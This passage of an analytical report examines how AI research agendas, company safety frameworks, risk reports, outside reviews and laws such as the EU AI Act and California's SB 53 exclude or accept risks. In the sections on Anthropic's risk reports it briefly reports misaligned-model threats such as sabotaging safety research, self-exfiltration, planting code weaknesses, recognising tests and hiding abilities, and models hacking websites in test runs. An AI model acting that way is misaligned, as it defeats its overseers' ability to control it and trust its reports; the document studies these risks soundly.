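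The revised agenda also calls for methods that preserve human agency, citing Kulveit and colleagues, and covers risks from interacting agents. It excludes projects devoted only to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but refers those applicants to a new Schmidt programme. This is the most useful referral in these documents because the organisation that excludes the work also funds it elsewhere.

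The referral on formal verification shows how quickly such information can go out of date. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system always behaves as specified. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences excluded it "for now", except for certified robustness. It doubted that conventional methods could establish important safety properties of the largest language models, and pointed to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

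DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for the second phase of ARIA's work on specialised AI that could use the programme's verification tools. ARIA then cancelled the selection of a team shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that programme director David Dalrymple had found every frontier model of the previous year more capable than he expected, and thought general-purpose AI would probably soon be able to do the job anyway. The risks that DeepMind has deferred could likewise arrive sooner than expected, even if AI never improves in a sudden jump.

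ARIA still funds formal verification and has expanded its work on the tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall with mathematically proven security, and the aim of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is to help people verify the growing amount of software that AI writes. But proving that a firewall works is different from proving that a language model is safe, which was the problem Schmidt excluded. ARIA's work never matched that problem exactly, since its tools were originally meant for controlling physical systems. Formal verification is no longer on Schmidt's list of exclusions, but it does not appear by name in any of the questions in the 2026 agenda.

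### A consensus and a definition

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors limit it to technical research and exclude AI policy research, but stress that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. They don't say who should do the policy research. Their scope is wider than "technical research" suggests, since it includes forecasting AI's effects on jobs and privacy, and research on helping economic and security institutions adapt to AI. Both bear on the risks DeepMind calls structural.

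The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* describes an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. Work to prevent collisions between self-driving cars, or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does "not automatically count" as existential safety research. It can count if researchers have a coherent plan for generalising the work and applying it to existential risk.

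The institute treats making AI more competent in the same way, whereas Shah and colleagues list it as a major way to reduce mistakes. Both can be right, because a more capable power-grid controller makes fewer errors, but the same capability in another system could help someone attack the grid. Under the condition, researchers must explain why the reduction in mistakes should outweigh the risk of misuse.

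If gradual disempowerment could cause an existential catastrophe, research analysing how would meet the definition. Research on reducing the risk meets it only if it is technical, so designing a new tax system wouldn't obviously qualify.

### Who excludes what, and who takes it up

| Problem | Who excludes it | Where they refer it | Who takes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of individual AI agents | The joint call | Nobody named | Shah and colleagues; Schmidt Sciences |
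| Risks from interacting agents | Shah and colleagues | Future work | The joint call; Schmidt Sciences |
| Power concentration | The joint call | "A distinct agenda" | Longview Philanthropy |
| Gradual disempowerment | Shah and colleagues | Future work | Kulveit and colleagues; Schmidt Sciences, in one question |
| Severe harm from mistakes | Shah and colleagues | Ordinary safety engineering | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in part |
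| Goal drift and superintelligence | Shah and colleagues | Future research | Schmidt Sciences, in part |
| Proofs about large language models | Schmidt Sciences, in 2024 | ARIA | Nobody clearly |
| AI policy in general | The joint call; Schmidt Sciences; the Singapore contributors | Nobody named in the current documents | Longview Philanthropy, for power concentration |
| Bias and existing inequalities | Schmidt Sciences and Longview Philanthropy, with exceptions | Nobody named | None of these funders |

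Work on the safety of individual agents has the most secure support, because it is the main business of several organisations. Power concentration has a funder in Longview, but its call has closed, and it expected a typical first grant to run for no more than 18 months. Gradual disempowerment has researchers but no dedicated funder in the table. Its support can also shift. According to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, Workshop Labs, a company set up to combat disempowerment, has joined the AI company Thinking Machines.

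A funder may exclude a topic from one call and still be interested in it. The joint call excludes AI that helps humans cooperate, including AI for democratic institutions, but the Cooperative AI Foundation published the results of a workshop on AI for democracy two months later. *For researchers*, a page by a group that works on AI and democracy, offers a map of open problems and help finding funding.

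Bias is the least covered risk in the table, although each document's scope is reasonable on its own and many researchers elsewhere study algorithmic fairness. A study of a chatbot's unfair answers about job applicants would fall outside DeepMind's plan because the harm isn't severe enough, and outside the joint call because it concerns a single agent. It also isn't what Longview means by power concentration. Schmidt Sciences would consider the study only if it addressed one of the questions in its agenda.

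### Guidance for applicants or cover for authors

An exclusion is useful if it helps someone make a better decision. The joint call rejects simple game-theory models unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents, so an economist knows what a proposal needs. A specialist in self-driving cars can meet the Future of Life Institute's definition by adding a plan. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* says its guidelines cover most of the reasons for rejection and invites people to suggest missing areas for future calls.

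Such guidance saves researchers a lot of work. If a clear list stops 100 of 300 teams from writing unsuitable proposals that take 40 hours each, it saves 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The list also keeps the money focused on fewer topics. The joint call's $10 million would fund ten grants of the maximum size, or 33 at the top of its smaller tier, and adding power concentration and policy would leave fewer grants for the problem its funders know best.

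Schmidt Sciences excluded catastrophic risk from its 2024 funding call, so a biosecurity researcher knew not to apply. But another funder couldn't tell whether Schmidt thought the risk was small, already receiving enough funding or too hard to study.

DeepMind's plan isn't a funding call, so its exclusion of structural risks doesn't guide applicants. The exclusion does make clear that the plan is incomplete, and Shah and colleagues say that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work. But because they don't name who should handle the structural risks or when to reconsider the exclusion, it mainly protects them from the criticism that they forgot these risks. That may not have been their motive. The technical plan alone took more than 100 pages, and a company that also proposed new political institutions would invite the objection that nobody elected it. The Singapore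 contributors had a similar reason to keep their scope narrow, since researchers from 11 countries can probably agree more easily on how to test a model than on how to regulate one.

These are good reasons for a narrow scope, but they don't explain why the exclusions are so vague. Shah and colleagues could have kept the same scope and stated whether anyone at Google DeepMind was working on gradual disempowerment. They could also have named a measurement that would lead the company to reconsider the exclusion, such as a specified fall in the share of national income that goes to wages.

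## AI company safety frameworks and risk reports

A research agenda guides what its authors study, while a company's safety framework guides which models the company releases and what staff must do before releasing them. If a framework leaves out a risk, staff can release a model without testing for that risk and still comply with it. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to such documents.

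### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a group that rates corporate risk management. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages that support it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

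Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

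One criterion is whether a company justifies excluding the risks it leaves out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% on it. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. They work from fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they can miss a risk without deciding to exclude it.

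Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so readers have no limit to compare a residual risk against.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Scoring also involves subjective judgement, and Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. They scored only what companies wrote, and a company may do less or more than that. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The study also predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks, which both discuss residual risk in more detail than a percentage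 score can convey.

### From inherent risk to acceptance at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) governs the models that Google DeepMind builds. It has separate steps for inherent risk, residual risk and risk acceptance.

1. Google has identified four areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or acts against its developers' wishes. The new model raises concerns about cyberattacks.
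2. Before the first release outside the company, testers assess the inherent risk by comparing the model's abilities with a capability threshold. For cyberattacks, the threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". If the model falls short, Google deems the risk acceptable.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, engineers add safeguards. They might train it to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts and protect the model's weights from theft.
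4. Testers attack the safeguards and assess the risk that remains. They also write a safety case.
5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Few AI documents follow the standard sequence of risk management as closely as Google's. But the outcome depends on what counts as "acceptable", and Google gives no figure for that. It concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also doesn't identify the governance function, so an outsider can't tell who accepts the risk.

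A model just below the threshold passes without any assessment of residual risk, even though its inherent risk may be nearly as high as that of a model just above. Version 3.1 of Google's framework partly addresses this by adding lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm from weapons and misalignment. Cyberattacks and manipulation still have only the upper threshold. Google chose to include manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025.

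Google doesn't require an acceptable residual risk at every stage of a model's life.

| Area | Release outside Google | High-risk use inside Google | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| AI research and misalignment | Required | Required | Not required |

High-risk internal use includes building the company's security systems or automating AI research. The difference between the rows makes sense if the main worry about misuse is people outside the company. Applied internally, a filter that stops the public from planning a cyberattack would mostly hinder Google's own security staff. A misaligned model, however, can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Google also protects the weights from theft in both areas, including during development.

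The first row leaves out employees who misuse a model. Google says this is because background checks, access restrictions and other baseline controls "effectively" address the risk, and it promises to monitor for changes. This implies that the risk is small, but Google doesn't estimate it or name an event that would prompt it to add safeguards.

### When a rival's model makes a risk acceptable

Google also considers other companies' models when it judges residual misuse risk. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk.

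Suppose, as an invented example, that Google's new model, with its safeguards, would give attackers a 0.3% chance a year of causing a disaster if it were the only such model. A rival has already released a similar model with hardly any safeguards, so most attackers use that one, and Google's model adds only 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. If Google's limit on added risk were 0.1 points, it could release the model with these safeguards only because the rival's was already available.

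Suppose the rival fixes its safeguards a year later. Attackers move to Google's model, which then adds up to 0.3 points, three times the limit, even though Google has changed nothing. A judgement that relies on a rival's weak safeguards should therefore include a condition for reopening it if those safeguards improve. Google says it may update its assessments after release and mentions new incidents as a reason, but it doesn't mention better safeguards elsewhere.

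Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure risk against their competitors. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, except that a careless company also lowers the standard for a careful one.

Google doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment, and that seems right. Rivals' models matter for misuse because an attacker needs only one model and can substitute one company's for another's. But a misaligned model that sabotages Google's security systems does the same damage whether or not a rival's model is sabotaging the rival.

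### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic previously committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's new policy has a table with one column for what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second column unilaterally. The columns differ most at the higher capability thresholds. For example, when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise governments on early detection. It recommends that the industry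 make a strong argument that even well-funded groups are unlikely to steal the model or trick it into helping them. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the RAND research institute.

The gap between the columns is an unusual exclusion because most authors who leave something out imply that their proposal is good enough without it. Anthropic describes what it believes would keep the risk reliably low and adds that it may not do all of it, so critics can at least measure the company against its own standard.

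Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. The company says the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and refers other concerns to its rules for users and its research on social impacts. It would handle unfair answers to job applicants there, for example. The policy also covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only whether AI can automate AI research. Anthropic says this is because AI is probably strongest in that field, the ability is easier to assess there, and faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. The first two reasons might stop being true, but Anthropic doesn't say what would make it test the other fields.

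Some of the plans are public goals on a separate roadmap, not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its recent bounties. Anthropic assessed this itself, but publishing a goal with a date lets outsiders ask whether it was met. The roadmap now also includes a date for addressing a possible gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks policies on dangerous releases may need an addition on the pace of research, and plans to publish a framework for this by mid-January.

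### Who accepts the risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must discuss the "remaining absolute risk" for each threat, which is residual risk in the narrow sense. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. Readers can then see both the absolute risk and the added risk, whereas Google considers rivals' models when it judges residual risk.

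The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also publish an analysis of how its models compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and governments.

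This is the best answer to "who accepts it?" in any of the documents so far. It brings the harder decision to people who don't run the company day to day. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. Interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties, so the officer would presumably decide when their own approval is no longer enough.

### The insiders Anthropic stopped counting

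On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer recruited by a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The company first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

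Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was worried about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the overall risk. For automated research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

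The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model, and the company couldn't withdraw it the way it can patch a jailbreak. Insider theft may still be the less likely route, but "less likely" isn't an estimate of its probability, and the harm could last much longer. The argument about sabotage is stronger, because a model could sabotage the company that trained it without anyone stealing the weights.

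The declaration lets critics see exactly what changed and argue with the reasons. It also has something close to a reopening condition. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". That would cover leaders who secretly train a model to help them seize power, a danger missing from Google DeepMind's research plan. Anthropic won't promise to follow this recommendation alone, but its own plan includes keeping records of all important AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff.

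Google, by contrast, raised its recommended security against model theft in April 2026. For three kinds of misuse, the new level addresses insider threats, with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for people with sensitive access. Google still excludes insiders who misuse a model without stealing it.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional promise because the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

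The argument depends on how much risk Anthropic's own models add and how much its influence reduces the risk from other companies' models. Suppose its models add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, while its research and example reduce the risk from other companies' models by 0.8 points. If Anthropic pauses and loses that influence, the total rises by 0.3 points. If its influence reduces that risk by only 0.3 points, pausing lowers the total by 0.2. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a company that earns money from its models has an interest in believing that its influence is large. The extra analysis that the policy requires when marginal risk matters would be a good place to publish estimates.

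Any developer can argue that acting alone achieves little, and Thompson raises the same objection to "someone else will do it". Google already makes a similar point, that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt comparable ones.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI says it thinks that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding anything in return. This would be licensing between companies, where one developer's candour makes it look acceptable for another to weaken its commitments. GovAI also notes that the new reports and roadmap still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

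Anthropic makes two conditional promises at the back of its policy. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures before continuing. These are conditions for reopening the promise it dropped. They may seldom apply, because rivals have reasons to keep their progress and safeguards secret, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

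The company has since acted alone anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. The policy allowed for the pause, since an April revision had clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. A pause on release doesn't refute the collective-action argument, because Anthropic can end it at any time and can keep using new models internally. But it weakens the claim that competition leaves a careful developer no room to wait, so the argument is a better reason to avoid promising a pause than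 to avoid pausing at all.

### What the Risk Reports leave out

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. In an April report on a model called Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or grew twentyfold.

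The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates limitations from matters outside its scope. Its section on misalignment lists four limitations: models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Any of these could make the "low" rating wrong, whereas matters outside the scope don't affect the rating.

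Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed but disputes several of the exclusions. The misalignment assessment covers the danger from present models, including the chance that they corrupt later ones, but not what future models might do themselves. It also leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz thinks this is too narrow, and cites the failures at OpenAI that led to a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because most of the harm there was incidental. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among the main threats. He understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

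His most interesting objection concerns the threats Anthropic does include. The company examines eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code, copying itself out of the company's control or sabotaging safety research, and argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that how the company handles eight dangers it has already thought about and prepared for can't show how it would cope with one it hasn't. Researchers have the same problem when they test a model on questions from its training data. They get a fair result only from questions they held back, but the company can't run an equivalent test because it has already thought about every danger on its list.

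One reply is that no risk assessment can cover unknown dangers one by one, and a list of eight pathways is still far more useful than a general assurance. Anthropic's February report also has a short section on "other pathways". But Mowshowitz's point limits what the "low" rating means, because the rating combines the residual risk from known pathways to disaster with a guess about the others.

Outside evaluators also have to limit what they assess. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It looked at each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, so it also considered unreleased models and the people and systems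 that monitor them. METR gave "indirect undermining of human control" its own heading among the exclusions. This makes the exclusion hard to miss, so none of the four companies can fairly cite the report as reassurance about that risk. But others often leave problems to independent evaluators, and when the evaluator also excludes one, readers have to look for another party that addresses it.

### A correction eleven months late

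The August report also corrected an earlier estimate. Anthropic uses classifiers, a type of automatic filter, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters weren't running on conversations with contractors until April 2026.

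Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote the February report. It has retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Anthropic had estimated its residual risk as though a safeguard was on, when it was off for one group of users. Similarly, the invented chatbot's 0.2% was correct only if the filter was working. Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but if one conversation in ten million was dangerous, about 13 of the 133 million conversations were dangerous.

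It also shows a weakness in requiring safeguards only for outside users. Google defines internal deployment as restricted to its employees and external deployment as release to "entities outside of Google". A contractor's access might count as either. A contractor who works for another firm and uses an unfiltered model from home is much closer to a member of the public than to a vetted engineer, and the baseline controls that justify Google's exclusion of internal deployment may not cover that person.

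Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, which outsiders probably couldn't have found. Readers should still raise every later risk estimate somewhat, because a company that missed one gap for eleven months may have missed others. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic also overlooked test runs in which its models had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

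### What METR found when it checked

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. Its first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined the February argument that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this argument and criticised, among other things, a weak survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) explains that it published two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to change the report's text in response. In the updated review, METR still found the support inadequate.

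This doesn't mean the risk was high. A residual-risk estimate can be correct but badly argued, in which case outsiders have no good reason to believe it. Anthropic had itself admitted in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

By August, Anthropic was less confident than before about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such tests can't show which model is more dangerous if every model passes them.

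METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold at double the normal rate of AI progress, where AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies a measure of combined computing power and efficiency by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81 (9 × 9).

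In its public August report, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the company's data.

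At a factor of 1.97, the year in the policy's example would multiply the measure by about 76 (9^1.97) instead of 81 (9^2), and no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure of that difference. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible reading of the central estimate, but it described the evidence poorly. A reader would reasonably have inferred some distance from the threshold, when the private report showed that there might be none.

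The difference has practical consequences under Anthropic's policy. Once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and omits information needed to judge the risk. Its promises to delay in certain circumstances also begin to apply. Below the threshold, an outside review is generally voluntary unless the trust requests one. Anthropic reworded the threshold in July, weeks before the report, to clarify that a steady rate of progress wouldn't count as a crossing, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. It said it wanted to capture the start of runaway improvement and had found this hard to define. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording but expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. He would rather companies honoured thresholds even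 when it seems unnecessary, because setting them in advance is meant to guard against persuasive excuses later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. That concern is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk that the report describes. METR listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what is in them.

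A shorter review of the August report's misalignment section had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, and readers never learn about a blocked review. Anthropic's own standard for full outside reviews is better, since it lets reviewers publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential information. METR expects different terms for future work.

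On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on research, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

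## AI laws and policy proposals

A company can't reword a law the way Anthropic reworded the threshold in its own policy in July. Exclusions in a law can also remove legal duties. When Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their plan, they lowered readers' expectations but didn't release anyone from a duty. If a law requires safety tests for image-recognition software but exempts software for armies, a supplier to an army may legally skip the tests.

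An exemption from a law removes only the duties in that law. An exempt supplier, for instance, still has to keep its contracts and obey export rules. To know whether an exempted field is unregulated, a reader has to look for other laws that apply to the same conduct.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes two broad exemptions from the AI Act, one for AI systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes and the other for research, development and prototyping before release.

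The word "exclusively" limits the first exemption. If a firm sells the same face-recognition program to an army and a police force, the Act applies to the program. The Act also applies if civilian rescuers later use an army's surveillance software, even temporarily. Such a change of use is a reopening condition, because outsiders can observe it and it restores the duties.

The AI Act's preamble, reprinted in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, gives two reasons for excluding defence and national security. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the preamble calls public international law the "more appropriate" framework for defence. In both cases, the argument is that someone else is better placed to regulate. The laws of war restrict how armies use weapons, and many states must review new weapons for legality, but these laws don't require a software supplier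 to keep test records or manage risks as the AI Act does. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

The AI Act's national security exemption is harder to apply. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act covers. For example, software that scans a crowd for terrorists could serve either purpose. The article adds that other laws may limit the exemption's effect.

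The research exemption makes sense for a student's prototype, which can hurt few people, but less so for the most advanced models, because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company that built it. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and developers of the largest general-purpose models have some duties before release if they intend to sell them. The rules therefore leave the largest gap for a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

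### Who judges the residual risk

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Judging the overall risk is valuable because small risks add up. But the article gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges it. In practice the provider usually does, since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

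Suppose a provider finds that its tool for screening job applicants treats 12 in every 1,000 unfairly, and reduces this to 4. At a firm with 50,000 applicants a year, the tool would still treat 200 people unfairly. The provider may judge that acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit that a critic could cite.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A hazard that nobody knows how to reduce therefore falls outside its scope, whereas under ISO 31000 the organisation would record the hazard and keep it under review.

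The Act can also shift responsibility for an excluded risk to another company. If a hiring firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, the firm becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, whether or not it agreed to. The original developer normally has to supply documentation and technical help, but it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Here the declared non-goal removes one of the developer's duties and leaves the hiring firm with less information for managing the risk.

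### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show in another way that they meet the legal duties behind it.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are close to the categories in Google's framework, but signatories must also look for others. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, study how each could arise and spread, and decide which are systemic. The examples in an appendix include discrimination and concentrated power,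 which AI safety agendas often leave out. A signatory can conclude that neither is a systemic risk of its model, but it must consider both.

Signatories then set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain why staying within them makes the risk acceptable. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty. For example, a hypothetical company sets its limit at a 20% chance that a novice with the model's help completes a dangerous laboratory task. Its tests give 15%, but it thinks the true figure could be 4 points higher. The risk is acceptable because 19% is still under the limit. If the true figure could be 6 points higher, the total would be 21% and the risk would be unacceptable.

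If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also assign responsibility for managing the risk within the company. As written, these requirements answer all six questions better than any company framework does.

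Each company sets its own risk tiers, so a lenient company may accept a risk that a strict one would reject. The public also sees much less than the AI Office, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents.

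The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
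3. evade the control of its developer or user.

An analysis by the California State Assembly lists exemptions that legislators added to the bill for lost share value, lawful activity of the federal government, and information that is already public in much the same form. The last exemption is a marginal-risk argument, but the final text usefully excludes other foundation models as public sources. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's answers by pointing to a rival's. Google's framework has no such restriction.

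SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. According to the Assembly's analysis of an earlier version, the bill didn't prescribe particular standards and asked developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, but it still gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise promising less.

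### A serious harm just outside the definition

Imagine a water company lets an AI agent, built on a frontier model, control the chlorine at a treatment plant. One night the agent misreads a faulty sensor and adds far too much chlorine. Nobody is watching, and 60 people are seriously injured.

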